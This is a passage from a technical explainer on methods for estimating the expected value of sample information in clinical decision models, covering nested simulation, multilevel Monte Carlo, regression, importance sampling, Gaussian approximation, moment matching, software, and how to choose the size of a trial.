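A second bias can work in the opposite direction. The analyst subtracts the payoff of the best option today, and Goda (2018) points out in *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* that this payoff is also a maximum of estimated averages, so it too is biased upward. If she estimates it from few runs, she cannot tell in advance whether the final answer will be too high or too low. This matters less in practice because she needs only one large set of runs to estimate that payoff.

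### What accuracy costs

Let N be the number of simulated data sets and M the number of inner draws for each. The random error in the average over data sets is proportional to 1/√N. In the ten-participant trial, the recorded payoff has a standard deviation of £639, so 1,000 data sets give a standard error of about £20 per patient. Over 10,000 patients this is £200,000, which could be enough to change whether the trial appears worth its cost.

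In the usual case, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/M. To reduce the total error to ε, the analyst must increase N in proportion to 1/ε² and M in proportion to 1/ε, so the number of model runs, N × M, grows as 1/ε³. Halving the error requires eight times as many runs, and an extra decimal place requires a thousand times as many. If the bias shrinks only as 1/√M, as with the single participant, the number of runs grows as 1/ε⁴. *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of the expected value of sample information* (Hironaka, Giles and colleagues, 2019) covers both cases with the formula ε^(−2−1/α), where the bias shrinks as 1/M^α and α is typically between one half and one.

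Goda's analysis implies that, when the bias shrinks as 1/M, M should grow with the cube root of the total number of runs and N with the two-thirds power of that total. If both constants of proportionality are 1, 10 million runs would mean about 46,000 data sets with 215 inner draws each, instead of 1,000 data sets with 10,000 draws each. In the ten-participant example, this cuts the standard error from £20 to £3 and adds no noticeable bias.

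Goda notes that this contradicts earlier advice, based on experiments, to devote more computation to the inner loop. But the theory gives only rates of growth, and the right numbers depend on the model. With 10 million runs of the multiple sclerosis model, 215 inner draws would leave a bias of roughly £1,000, and 10,000 outer draws with 1,000 inner ones would work better. A longer inner loop also suits MCMC, since each new data set needs start-up time before the first usable draw. A pilot like that of Oakley and colleagues is therefore a better guide than the cube-root rule.

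### Multilevel Monte Carlo

Hironaka and colleagues reduce the computation needed for an error of ε to the order of 1/ε², the same rate as for an ordinary average with no inner loop. Their method, *multilevel Monte Carlo*, gets most of the answer from a crude calculation, then estimates its error and corrects for it.

The crude calculation uses 16 inner draws for each of a very large number of data sets. On a smaller number of data sets, the analyst estimates how much the answer changes when she goes from 16 draws to 32. On fewer still, she estimates the change from 32 to 64, and so on. Adding all the changes to the crude answer gives, on average, what she would have got by using the largest number of draws throughout:

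E[P_L] = E[P₀] + E[P₁ − P₀] + … + E[P_L − P_(L−1)]

where P_ℓ is the value recorded for a data set with 16 × 2^ℓ inner draws.

This saves work only if the changes vary little from one data set to the next. Hironaka and colleagues therefore compute each change from a single set of draws, taking the value estimated from the full set and subtracting the average of the values estimated from its two halves. Suppose six of ten participants respond and the analyst takes 32 draws from the posterior. Each estimate is the average value of adoption, or £0 if that average is negative, because rejection is then better. If adoption averages £500 in one half and £100 in the other, the full set gives £300 and the two halves also average £300, so the change is zero. If adoption averages £500 and −£100, the full set gives £200, but the halves give £500 and £0, which average £250, so the change is −£50.

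A change therefore occurs only when the two halves have different best options. As M grows, the chance of this falls as 1/√M, and so does the typical size of the change when it occurs. The variance of the changes then falls as 1/M^1.5, while the computation per data set grows only in proportion to M. With the best allocation, each level uses about 42% as many data sets as the previous level and takes about 84% as much computation, so the total computation stays bounded however many levels the analyst adds.

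The method also avoids MCMC because, by Bayes' rule, a posterior average equals an average over prior draws weighted in proportion to the likelihood each gives the simulated data. With weighted draws, agreement between the halves no longer makes the change exactly zero, but the remainder shrinks fast enough not to affect the rate. A large study can, however, give almost every draw from the prior a weight near zero. Hironaka and colleagues then draw from an approximation to the posterior and adjust the weights to match, which requires a good approximation.

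Their proof that the cost grows as 1/ε² needs four conditions:

- Payoffs have fixed upper and lower limits.
- The chance that the data land within a small distance of a tie is at most proportional to that distance.
- The gap between the best option and the next best grows at least in proportion to the distance from a tie, until it reaches some minimum size.
- The likelihood, divided by its average over the prior, has a finite moment of some order above two, so that extreme weights are rare.

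If the last condition holds only at order two, the required computation increases by a factor of (log 1/ε)². The single-participant example doesn't meet the condition on ties, because 40% of the possible data produce an exact tie.

Hironaka and colleagues tested the method on an artificial model with three treatments and 12 uncertain inputs, some of them correlated, in which the EVPI is $4,064 per person. The table shows how much less computation the method needed than plain nesting for a required error of $0.50.

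| Proposed study | Patients | Inputs it informs | EVSI per person | Saving in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects in a cohort | 100 | 3 | $25 | 52-fold |
| Small randomized trial | 100 | 3 | $1,031 | 35-fold |
| Large multicentre trial | 1,000 | 6 | $1,787 | 118-fold |

The method saves less computation when the analyst tolerates a larger error, and an error of 50 cents per patient would change few funding decisions. Its relative error is also larger for small EVSI values, because it estimates the gap between EVPI and EVSI. For the cohort study, the EVSI is the EVPI of $4,064 minus an estimated gap of $4,039, or $25, so an error of one dollar is 4% of the result.

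The tests support the theory more strongly than the method's practical use. Some inputs are normally distributed, so payoffs are unbounded and the proof does not strictly apply, yet the variances fell about as fast as predicted. However, the researchers compared their method with a version of nested simulation that used the same weighted draws, and left comparisons with MCMC and regression to later work. They also knew the exact posterior for most of the inputs, which an analyst with a real model often does not.

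*Evaluating the Reliability of Value of Information Methods* (2025), a conference poster on EVPPI, offers some independent support. It reports 12,000 simulations on computer-generated Markov models, in which patients move between states of health. It recommends multilevel Monte Carlo when inputs are correlated or the model is complex, and a regression method for simple models with uncorrelated inputs. Its reference values came from nested simulation with only 100 outer draws, which would leave a standard error of £64 in the ten-participant example. The individual comparisons must therefore be noisy, although this noise partly averages out over so many models.

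### Replacing the inner loop with one model run

Before these methods existed, analysts looked for problems where they could avoid the inner loop. Ades, Lu and Claxton (2004), in *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations in Medical Decision Modeling*, derived both single-loop and nested methods for medical decisions with several sources of uncertainty. A single loop is enough when the posterior has a simple formula and the expected payoff depends only on the posterior means.

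The first requirement holds for *conjugate* priors, which keep the same form after an update. The Beta prior in the running example is conjugate. The table gives three common cases.

| Unknown quantity | Prior | Data | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | Beta(a, b) | y responders among n patients | (a + y)/(a + b + n) |
| Mean gain in quality of life | Normal, mean m and variance v | Average x among n patients, with variance w between patients | (m/v + nx/w)/(1/v + n/w) |
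| Side effects per year | Gamma, mean a/b | y events in n patient-years | (a + y)/(b + n) |

If the payoff is linear in the inputs, as in the running example, the analyst puts the posterior means into the model and runs it once per data set. A calculation with 1,000 data sets then takes 1,000 runs instead of 10 million, or 100 seconds instead of 11.6 days. This also removes the noise from the inner simulation, so the upward bias disappears.

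The shortcut also works for sums of products if the inputs multiplied together are independent after the update. In the two-drug model of Brennan and colleagues, the cost of hospital care is the share of patients admitted × days in hospital × cost per day. If these inputs are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means. The whole model has this form, so Brennan and colleagues could have valued most of their studies without an inner loop.

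Chávez and Henrion, in *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models* (1994), had gone further and used linear approximations for nonlinear models. They fitted a linear regression of each option's payoff on the inputs and treated the difference between the two best options' payoffs as normally distributed. The value of a study then reduces to one integral, which depends on how much the study would shrink the variance of that difference. For the ten-participant trial, this gives £270, while the exact value is £308. For the single participant, it gives £44 instead of the exact value of £0, because a normal distribution always leaves some chance that the decision will change.

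### Models that break the shortcuts

Markov models, a standard tool of health economics, are not linear in their transition probabilities, because they multiply these probabilities over many cycles. Suppose the yearly chance of staying well is equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.95. At the average of 0.9, 12% of patients would still be well after 20 years, but the expected share is 20%, the average of 4% at 0.85 and 36% at 0.95. An analyst who put the mean into the model would therefore miscalculate the payoff and might make the wrong decision.

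Even in a model built only from products, multiplying the means of correlated inputs gives the wrong expected value. In the two-drug model, a hospital stay lasts 5.2 days and costs 400 a day on average, so the product of the means is 2,080. With standard deviations of 1 day and 200 per day, a correlation of 0.5 raises the expected cost of a stay to 2,180. The analyst can add the missing 100 by hand here, but she has to work out the posterior correlation for every simulated data set. Markov models usually have correlated inputs too, because the probabilities of staying in a state or leaving it must add up to one.

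A model can also fail the conjugacy requirement. Brennan and colleagues list the Weibull distribution, common in survival analysis, among those with no simple update. Conjugacy also commonly fails when the model expresses a treatment's effect as an odds ratio, with a normal prior on its logarithm, but the trial counts events. Analysts can often restore conjugacy in this case by treating the trial's estimated log odds ratio as normally distributed, as Hironaka and colleagues did, though the approximation is poor when events are rare.

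Patient-level simulations are the hardest case. They follow thousands of simulated patients one at a time through chance events, so the payoff varies from run to run even with fixed inputs. Simulating more patients per run reduces this noise but makes each run slower. Oakley and colleagues mention models that take an hour per run, so even a single loop of 1,000 runs would take about six weeks. The only practical option they saw was to replace the model with a fast statistical approximation of it.

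## Four faster estimates for clinical decision models

Between 2015 and 2018, health economists published four methods that avoid most or all of the extra model runs that make nested simulation slow. They start from the probabilistic analysis, saved as a table in which each row holds one draw of the inputs and the payoff that the model returned for each option. From these rows, the analyst estimates the *posterior mean payoff* of each option, which is what she would expect it to pay after seeing the study's data. EVSI then takes one line:

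EVSI ≈ average over rows of [max over d of m(d)] − max over d of [average over rows of m(d)]

where m(d) is the estimated posterior mean payoff of option d in that row. The methods differ in how they estimate m(d).

### Regression on the simulated results

Suppose the analyst has 10,000 rows for the running example and has simulated a ten-participant trial for each. In about 1,050 rows, six participants respond. The response rates in those rows are draws from the posterior given six responders, so the average payoff of adoption across them is close to its posterior mean of £333. Nested simulation would generate new posterior draws to estimate this mean, but the analyst can use the existing rows.

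In most trials the results vary continuously, so no two rows match and she cannot group them. Strong, Oakley and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the Expected Value of Sample Information Using the Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis*, fit a curve through the rows instead. They write each simulated payoff as

payoff = g(summary statistic) + error

where g is the posterior mean payoff. The error averages zero by construction, so an ordinary regression of payoff on summary statistic recovers g. The steps are:

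1. In each row, simulate a data set from that row's inputs and reduce it to a summary statistic.
2. For each option, regress the payoff on the summary statistic across all rows.
3. Use the fitted values as m(d).

In the ten-participant trial, the correct curve is a straight line, −£3,667 + £667 × responders, which is positive for six or more responders. Averaging its values, with negative ones set to zero, gives £307.69, apart from random error. Analysts rarely know the curve's shape in advance, so Strong and colleagues use a *generalized additive model*, which builds a smooth curve from short polynomial pieces.

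The method was tested on a decision tree with two treatments and four uncertain inputs. The table compares the method with nested simulation and with the single-loop shortcut, which puts posterior means into the model. All three used a million simulated data sets, and nested simulation took 10,000 inner draws for each data set.

| Proposed study | Nested simulation | Regression | Single-loop shortcut |
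|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects, 60 patients | $5,569 | $5,580 | $5,565 |
| Quality of life after the event, 100 patients | $1,886 | $1,861 | $1,884 |
| Randomized trial, 200 patients per arm | $3,031 | $3,035 | $3,245 |
| Average processor time | 4.9 days | 8 seconds | 1 second |

The shortcut overvalues the randomized trial by about $200 because, unlike regression, it assumes that the estimated log odds ratio is normally distributed. On average, only 4.4% of patients on the new treatment have the event, or about nine in an arm of 200, and with so few events the estimate's distribution is skewed.

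A million rows is far more than most analysts have. With 10,000 rows, the regression estimate for the quality-of-life study had a standard error of $163, about 9% of the study's value. The error is this large because the study informs only one input, and variation in the others scatters the payoff around the curve. For the same reason, regression needed about 16 times as many rows as the shortcut to reach the same precision for this study.

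The same averaging could help with patient-level simulations, where chance events add noise to every run. Strong and colleagues argue that the regression also smooths out this noise, so an analyst could simulate one patient per row, as long as patients in the model do not affect one another. They had not yet tried this on a patient-level model.

The method's weak point is the fit of the curve. If the summary differs in every row, a curve flexible enough to pass through every simulated payoff gives the EVPI, just as nested simulation does with a single inner draw. A curve that is too stiff misplaces the point where the decision changes. Strong and colleagues advise plotting the residuals (the gaps between the simulated payoffs and the curve) and looking for a U or S shape. Unequal spread in the residuals matters less, because EVSI depends only on the posterior means.

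Jackson and colleagues extended the regression method from treatment choices to estimation problems. With squared-error loss, EVSI is the variance of the fitted values. In the ten-participant trial, the variance of the fitted response rates is two thirds of the prior variance, which matches the 67% in the earlier comparison of the two payoffs. They used the method to value new surveys for estimating HIV prevalence in London, a problem that involved no treatment decision.

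### Reweighting existing runs

Nicolas Menzies's method, published in 2016, weights the saved rows by the likelihood each gives the simulated data, as multilevel Monte Carlo does with its prior draws. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. Kunst and colleagues set out the steps:

1. For each row, estimate every option's expected payoff given only the inputs that the study informs. This is the calculation behind EVPPI, and it averages out the other inputs.
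2. Simulate a data set from the inputs in row s.
3. Compute the likelihood of that data set under the inputs in every row r, and divide by the total so that the weights add up to one.
4. Average the payoffs from the first step using these weights. The result is m(d) for row s.

In symbols, with η(d, r) for the payoff from the first step and L(s, r) for the likelihood of data set s under the inputs in row r,

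m(d, s) = Σ over r of η(d, r) × L(s, r) / Σ over r of L(s, r)

Suppose six of ten participants respond. A row with response rate p has likelihood proportional to p⁶(1 − p)⁴, so a row with a rate of 0.55 gets 34 times the weight of a row with a rate of 0.21. Across many rows, the weighted average payoff of adoption is again £333.

The analyst does not have to fit a curve to the study's results, so a trial with ten outcomes is hardly more difficult than a trial with one. She must write the likelihood as a function, which the computer evaluates for every pair of rows, or 10 billion times for 100,000 rows. The first step usually relies on a regression of the payoff on the inputs, so a poor fit there also affects the answer.

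Large studies cause the most trouble because the likelihood shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. If 900 of 1,500 participants respond, their exact sequence of responses has a probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁸ even at a response rate of 0.6, and standard computer arithmetic rounds this to zero. Working with logarithms avoids the rounding, but few rows still have much weight, and multilevel Monte Carlo has the same difficulty. With 2,500 rows drawn from the Beta(2,3) prior, the weighted average for this trial would be about as precise as one from 130 equally weighted rows. If the trial measured a second, independent input just as precisely, the equivalent number would fall to about seven.

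### Shrinking the prior draws

In *A Gaussian Approximation Approach for Value of Information Analysis*, Jalal and Alarid-Escudero (2018) regress the payoff on the inputs that the study would inform, rather than on the data. If the analyst also knew how the posterior means of those inputs would vary across possible data sets, she could put those means into the fitted curve to get the payoffs.

The approximation is that posterior means are spread out like draws from the prior, only closer to the prior mean. For a study of n participants, she replaces each draw with

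prior mean + √(n/(n + n₀)) × (draw − prior mean)

Here n₀ is the *prior effective sample size*, the number of observations the prior is equivalent to. For a Beta(a,b) prior, it is a + b, which is five in the running example. With ten participants, the shrinkage factor is √(10/15), or 0.816, so a response rate of 0.55 becomes 0.522 and a rate of 0.21 becomes 0.245.

The formula is exact when the prior and the data are both normal. The variance of the posterior mean is then n/(n + n₀) times the prior variance, so its standard deviation is the prior standard deviation times the square root of that fraction. The preprint of the comparison by Heath and colleagues omits the square root, and an analyst who copied the formula from there would value the ten-participant trial at £200.

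With the square root in place, the approximation does well for the larger trials and badly for the smallest.

| Participants | Exact EVSI | Gaussian approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £0 | £51.1 |
| 2 | £142.9 | £116.9 |
| 3 | £142.9 | £164.4 |
| 4 | £214.3 | £199.6 |
| 10 | £307.7 | £302.9 |
| 20 | £360.9 | £359.2 |

The exact value rises in steps, because every odd-numbered participant adds nothing, while the approximation is a smooth curve through them. By ten participants the steps are small and the error is under 2%. The older approach of Chávez and Henrion gives a less accurate result, £270. It replaces the whole distribution with a normal one, whereas shrinking the draws keeps the skewed shape of the prior.

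With one participant, the posterior mean can take only two values, one third and one half. The approximation replaces these with a continuous distribution that has the same mean and variance, and it assigns a 13% probability to values above one half, which no result could produce. So the method suits whole studies much better than single observations. An active learner that used it to value labels one at a time could request labels that cannot change the decision.

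The great advantage is speed across sample sizes. The regression and n₀ do not depend on n, so once the analyst has both she can value a trial of any size by changing the shrinkage factor. The harder task is finding n₀ when the prior and the data are not one of the convenient pairs. It follows from how much the posterior mean varies across simulated data sets:

n₀ = n × (variance of the prior / variance of the posterior mean − 1)

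Jalal and Alarid-Escudero offered two ways to estimate the effective sample size. One runs MCMC on many simulated data sets, which is slow. The other uses the variance of a summary statistic, which is fast but can be inaccurate. Li, Jalal and Heath (2025), in *A Nonparametric Approach for Estimating the Effective Sample Size in Gaussian Approximation*, borrow the regression idea, regressing the input on a summary of the simulated data and taking the variance of the fitted values.

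Li and colleagues tried all three methods on seven combinations of prior and data. In one, patients have exponentially distributed event times and the prior describes the probability of an event. MCMC took 285 minutes and gave an n₀ of 4.9, regression took under a second and gave 5.0, and the summary-statistic method gave 7.3. With a gamma prior and exponential data, regression gave 20.9 and MCMC gave 22.5. They list the exact answer as 20, but the variance formula above gives 21, so regression was slightly more accurate than their table indicates.

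### A correction for nonlinear models

When the payoff is not linear in the inputs, the original Gaussian approximation introduces the same error as putting the average yearly chance of staying well, 0.9, into the 20-year Markov model.

Li, Jalal and Heath (2024), in *Estimating the EVSI with Gaussian Approximations and Spline-Based Series Methods*, add a term for the uncertainty that remains after the study:

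posterior mean payoff ≈ g(m) + ½ × V × g″(m)

where g is the fitted curve, m is the posterior mean of the input, V is its posterior variance, and g″ measures how sharply the curve bends. For the patients in that model, whose yearly chance is either 0.85 or 0.95, g(m) is 0.9²⁰, or 12.2%. The variance is 0.0025 and g″ is 380 × 0.9¹⁸, or about 57, so the correction adds 7.1 percentage points. The result is 19.3%, close to the exact 19.9%.

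With a normal prior and normal data, V is the prior variance times n₀/(n + n₀). (The preprint has n/(n + n₀) here, but that factor gives the variance of the posterior mean.) In other cases, Li and colleagues estimate V from the *Fisher information*, a measure of how precisely an input can be estimated from a given kind of data.

One of their tests has a payoff difference of 5,000θ² − 1,000, where θ is normal with mean zero and variance 0.2, and n₀ is five. For a study of ten participants, the exact EVSI is 323. The uncorrected method's error depends on what the analyst shrinks. Shrinking θ and then squaring it gives 234, while shrinking θ² as a regression term, as Heath and colleagues describe, gives 395. Li and colleagues report that the uncorrected method overestimated EVSI by a wide margin in their nonlinear tests, which fits the second version. The corrected method gives the exact value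 of 323 here because the payoff has no terms beyond the square.

They also tested the methods on a Markov model of a genetic disorder with four uncertain inputs. For studies of hospital visits, which affect the payoff almost linearly, every method gave similar values. For studies of how often the treatments fail, the uncorrected approximation was sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The corrected approximation agreed with nested simulation for sample sizes above 30. Below that, regression on the study's results was more accurate, because the estimates of m and V are both less accurate in small samples. But regression overestimated EVSI when the payoff depended on the fourth power of an input, apparently because the fitted curve didn't match the shape of that relationship.

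### Rescaling the payoffs

Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2016), in *Efficient Monte Carlo Estimation of the Expected Value of Sample Information*, shrink the payoffs themselves. Their method, *moment matching*, keeps the inner loop of nested simulation but runs it for a few dozen data sets instead of thousands. The payoff is usually the difference between two options, which reduces the problem to one quantity:

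1. For each row, estimate the expected payoff given only the inputs that the study informs, as for EVPPI.
2. Pick 30 to 50 values spread evenly through the prior of those inputs, and simulate one data set from each.
3. For each data set, find the posterior, usually by MCMC, and run the model on draws from it to get the variance of the payoff.
4. Subtract the average of these variances from the variance of the payoff in the probabilistic analysis. The remainder, σ², is the variance of the posterior mean payoff.
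5. Shrink the payoffs from the first step towards their mean until their variance equals σ².

The last step uses the formula

m = average payoff + (σ / τ) × (η − average payoff)

where η is the payoff from the first step and τ is its standard deviation.

A few dozen data sets are enough because the posterior variance changes little from one data set to the next, and not at all when the prior and the data are both normal. The posterior mean changes a lot, so nested simulation needs many more data sets to estimate it.

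The first step matters because EVSI depends on the tails of the distribution, where decisions change. Suppose the payoff is the difference between a skewed input, which the study measures, and a normal input with a much larger spread, which it doesn't. The saved payoffs are then almost normally distributed, but the posterior means from the study are skewed, so shrinking the saved payoffs directly would give the wrong shape.

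Heath and colleagues needed 30 posterior updates, which took four to six seconds, on the decision tree that Strong and colleagues used. Their estimates centred close to those from nested simulation, with a slight upward bias for a trial that informed two probabilities at once. Nested simulation took 2.4 days for that trial.

Moment matching is fast only when the model runs quickly. Thirty updates with 10,000 draws each still require 300,000 model runs, which would take 24 days for the multiple sclerosis model in the previous section, at seven seconds per run. Heath and colleagues recommend moment matching for fast models whose study data are hard to summarise.

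The method is less accurate when the study has little value, because σ² is then a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose the payoff has a variance of 100 before the study and 98 after it. The true σ is 1.41, but an error of up to 1% in the second variance can put the estimate anywhere from 1.0 to 1.7. Kunst and colleagues advise using the method when the inputs being studied account for much of the uncertainty, ideally with an EVPPI above 40% of the EVPI.

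Small studies are a problem for moment matching too. In the running example, the payoff is linear and the variance of the posterior mean is exactly n/(n + 5) of the prior variance. Moment matching therefore gives the same values as the Gaussian approximation, including £51 for the single participant. Heath and colleagues suggest more than 20 observations as a rule of thumb, especially for yes-or-no data.

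The original version needs a new set of updates for each sample size. *Estimating the Expected Value of Sample Information across Different Sample Sizes* (2018) adds a nonlinear regression so that one set of updates covers a range of sizes.

### The four methods on published models

Once each method had passed tests chosen by its inventors, the open question was how they would do on the same realistic problems. The comparison by Heath and colleagues, which also supplied the timings for nested simulation in the previous section, applied all four to three published models:

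- The chemotherapy model compares two treatments with different rates of side effects. The proposed trial has 150 patients per arm and records six outcomes.
- The chronic pain model has ten health states. The proposed study collects two quality-of-life scores from up to 150 patients, of whom only 68.7% return the questionnaire.
- The colorectal cancer model evaluates screening. The proposed study is observational and tests up to 1,500 people once for precancerous growths, to learn how the risk changes with age.

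The table gives run times in minutes, compared with weeks or months for nested simulation on the first two models.

| Method | Chemotherapy | Chronic pain, five sample sizes | Colorectal cancer, several sample sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 6 | 12 | 27 |
| Importance sampling | 4 | 86 | 91 |
| Gaussian approximation | 7 | 22 | 7 |
| Moment matching | 1.5 | 2.5 | 492 |

Moment matching was fastest on the two quick models and slowest on the colorectal model, which is much slower and had to be run 250,000 times. The Gaussian approximation showed the reverse pattern. Much of its computing time went to the nested sampling used to find n₀, which was needed only once per model. The regression method that Li and colleagues have since published for n₀ should cut these times considerably when the data have a good summary.

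Importance sampling looks faster in the first column than it is, because Heath and colleagues gave it only 20,000 rows, compared with 100,000 for regression. With 100,000 rows, importance sampling would have taken more than two hours.

To measure accuracy, they repeated each calculation 200 times on the first two models. On the chemotherapy model, all four methods came close to the nested value, but only moment matching's 95% range included it. That range was also much wider than the others, so a single run of moment matching could easily be further from the true value than a run of a slightly biased method. On the chronic pain model, the ranges for moment matching and importance sampling included the nested value at every sample size, and regression had the narrowest ranges.

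Regression gave wrong estimates for the chronic pain model until the researchers summarized the quality-of-life scores by the geometric means of the scores and of one minus the scores. The scores follow a beta distribution, and these two statistics capture all the information the scores contain about it, which the ordinary mean and variance do not. Few analysts would think of this pair unprompted, and without a nested result to compare against, they might not notice the error.

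The colorectal model had no nested result. The four methods broadly agreed, except that importance sampling failed at 1,500 participants and its estimates were slightly too high between 500 and 1,000. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because importance sampling, the Gaussian approximation and moment matching all start by estimating how the payoff depends on the studied inputs, usually with a regression. An error in that estimate could push all three in the same direction.

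The inventors of the methods took part in the comparison, and some checked the code for their own methods. That makes careless mistakes less likely, but analysts without their experience may get worse results.

### Choosing a method

Accuracy and speed were broadly similar, so the choice of method depends mostly on the model, the study and the analyst's skills. The table draws on guidance from Kunst and colleagues.

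| Method | What it needs besides the saved rows | Where it does poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | A good summary of each simulated data set | More than five or six outcomes |
| Importance sampling | A likelihood function and the EVPPI estimates | Large studies |
| Gaussian approximation | n₀ for each input the study informs | Small n₀, or more than five or six outcomes |
| Moment matching | A Bayesian analysis of the data, the EVPPI estimates and the model itself | Slow models, very small studies, low EVPPI |

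Regression is a sensible first choice for most trials because they have one or two main outcomes that researchers already know how to summarise. It is also the easiest method for someone who has the results of a probabilistic analysis but no access to the model, often because a company owns it. The Gaussian approximation is more attractive when the analyst wants to compare many sample sizes, especially with the correction for nonlinear models.

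Moment matching takes more work to set up because the analyst has to write the Bayesian analysis of the trial before the trial runs. Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio see this as an advantage, since the trial team can use the same analysis on the real data. Moment matching also handles complications such as missing outcomes without a special summary. When a study has many outcomes and the model is too slow to rerun, importance sampling may be the only practical method of the four, as long as the study isn't too large.

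An analyst with many outcomes could also keep the regression method and change the type of regression. Li and colleagues suggest Gaussian processes, which predict each value from similar rows, when there are more than five summary statistics, and they list neural networks as another option. A network trained with squared-error loss to predict the payoff from the whole simulated data set estimates the same posterior mean as the curve of Strong and colleagues. In principle, it could find its own summary and spare the analyst the trouble she would have had with the chronic pain scores. It could also overfit, which biases EVSI upward, so she would need to check its predictions on rows kept out of training. Li and colleagues used splines, not networks, in their own tests.

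### Software

Jackson's *voi for Value of Information calculation* describes a package for the statistical language R that calculates EVPI, EVPPI and EVSI. It accompanies a 2024 textbook on value of information in health economics. The user supplies the saved inputs and payoffs, then picks a built-in study design or writes a short function that simulates and summarises the data. The package calculates EVSI by regression by default, and can calculate it for several sample sizes in one call.

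Three of the four methods rely on EVPPI in some form. To estimate it, voi fits a generalized additive model for up to four inputs and a Gaussian process for five or more. It also offers regression trees, which Jackson tried on a chemotherapy model with 14 uncertain inputs. Learning all 14 exactly would give perfect information, so the EVPPI should equal the EVPI. The two estimates were very close, and the calculation took 16 seconds. Jackson calls this promising but notes that nobody has tested the trees systematically for this purpose. The package also includes nested simulation, with a warning that it is generally too slow for realistic models.

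Analysts who don't work in R can use the Sheffield Accelerated Value of Information tool (SAVI), a website that calculates EVPPI by regression. Kunst and colleagues explain how to get EVSI from it. The analyst adds the summary of each simulated data set to her table as an extra column, then uploads that column as though it were another input. The "EVPPI" that SAVI reports for this column is the study's EVSI.

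The R package EVSI implements moment matching and can plot results from any of the four methods. The original code for the Gaussian approximation is in *feralaes/VOI-Gaussian-Approximation*.

Nested simulation of the 24 trial designs for the online weight-maintenance programme could have taken months. In *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective*, the researchers instead ran their diabetes model for 3,000 draws of the inputs, simulated 3,000 results for each design from a normal distribution, and used SAVI for the regressions. They could reuse the same model runs for every design. But with only 3,000 rows, random error could determine the order of two designs with similar values, so the standard errors matter as much as the ranking.

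## Choosing the size and design of a clinical study

An EVSI of £307.69 per patient does not settle whether the ten-participant trial deserves funding. The funder also has to know how many patients the decision will affect and what the trial will cost. The *expected net benefit of sampling* (ENBS) puts these together:

ENBS(n) = P × EVSI(n) − C(n)

where P is the number of future patients and C(n) is the cost of a study with n participants. A study is worth funding if its ENBS is above zero, and the best size is the one with the highest ENBS.

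Suppose the decision affects 1,000 future patients, and the trial costs £50,000 to set up plus £2,000 per participant. For an even number of participants n, the EVSI in this example is £62.50 × n(7n + 26)/((n + 3)(n + 5)).

| Participants | Value to 1,000 patients | Cost of the trial | ENBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £307,692 | £70,000 | £237,692 |
| 20 | £360,870 | £90,000 | £270,870 |
| 26 | £375,973 | £102,000 | £273,973 |
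| 30 | £383,117 | £110,000 | £273,117 |
| 40 | £395,349 | £130,000 | £265,349 |

The best trial has 26 participants. Going from 24 to 26 adds £4,325 of value and costs £4,000, while going from 26 to 28 costs the same but adds only £3,792. The size doesn't have to be exact, since any even number from 20 to 34 comes within about £3,200 of the best.

The best trial size grows roughly with the square root of the number of patients. For 10,000 patients, it is 92 participants. For 200 patients, no trial is worth running, since even the best one, with ten participants, has an ENBS of −£8,462. Yet perfect information would be worth £87,500 to those 200 patients, more than the £70,000 cost of the ten-participant trial.

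### Counting the patients who benefit

P is often the least certain number in the formula. *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials* (Flight, Brennan and colleagues, 2025) suggests estimating P by multiplying the number of new cases a year by the number of years for which the decision will stand. The number of cases may come from a registry, but the number of years is a forecast of when something better will replace the treatment. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies* (Heaps and Gavan, 2026) notes that analysts often pick an arbitrary horizon, such as ten years, and asks them to justify their choice.

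The 1,000 patients in the running example could be 100 new patients a year for ten years. The table shows how the best trial changes under less generous assumptions.

| Assumption | Patients who count | Best size | ENBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 benefit in full | 1,000 | 26 | £274,000 |
| Benefits to later patients lose 3.5% of their value a year | 861 | 24 | £222,000 |
| The results take two years to arrive | 800 | 22 | £199,000 |
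| Only 60% of patients get the treatment if the trial supports it | 600 | 20 | £127,000 |
| All three together | 398 | 14 | £56,000 |

None of these assumptions is extreme, but together they remove four fifths of the ENBS. *Discounting*, in the second row, is the usual practice of giving less weight to later costs and benefits. The uptake row is simple here because the service currently rejects the treatment, so all the trial's value comes from patients who switch to it. Heath, Brennan and Grimm point out in *Health Technology Decision-Making in an Imperfect World* that the standard EVSI for an individual patient assumes full uptake of whichever treatment turns out best. Analysts commonly correct for this by reducing the population, as above.

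The cost of waiting also depends on what patients receive in the meantime. In the example they stay on the old treatment, which is the better choice on present knowledge, so a delay only postpones the benefit of the trial. If the new treatment already looked better and the service withheld it until the results arrived, every patient treated before then would lose its expected benefit. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence* subtracts a cost of this kind in planning a trial. This cost disappears if doctors can use the new treatment while the research goes on.

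Two other costs are easy to miss. In the example, the service expects to lose £1,000 on each participant's treatment. If the £2,000 covers only running the trial, each participant costs £3,000 in total and the best size drops from 26 to 20. Switching treatments may also cost money, such as for new equipment or training. A one-off switching cost of £100,000 would lower the ENBS of the ten-participant trial by about £28,000, because the service has a 28% chance of paying it.

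### Why power calculations give different sizes

Most trial teams instead pick a significance level, which limits how often a useless treatment passes the test, and an effect they would not want to miss. They then recruit enough people to detect that effect with a chosen probability, usually 80% or 90%, called the *power* of the trial.

If the team wants 90% power to detect a response rate of 0.6, using a one-sided 5% test against a rate of 0.5, the usual formula gives about 211 participants, at a cost of £472,000. If the decision affects 1,000 patients, perfect information is worth only £437,500, so the study can't be worth its cost. The formula still gives 211 if the decision affects a million patients, but the size with the highest expected value net of cost is then about 960. The two sizes match only when the decision affects roughly 50,000 people.

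*Determining optimal sample sizes for multi-stage randomized clinical trials* (2008) describes the error rates in conventional sample size calculations as "somewhat arbitrarily chosen". Kunst and colleagues object that such calculations ignore how else the money could be spent, so a team can propose a large and expensive trial whose findings would have little value to society.

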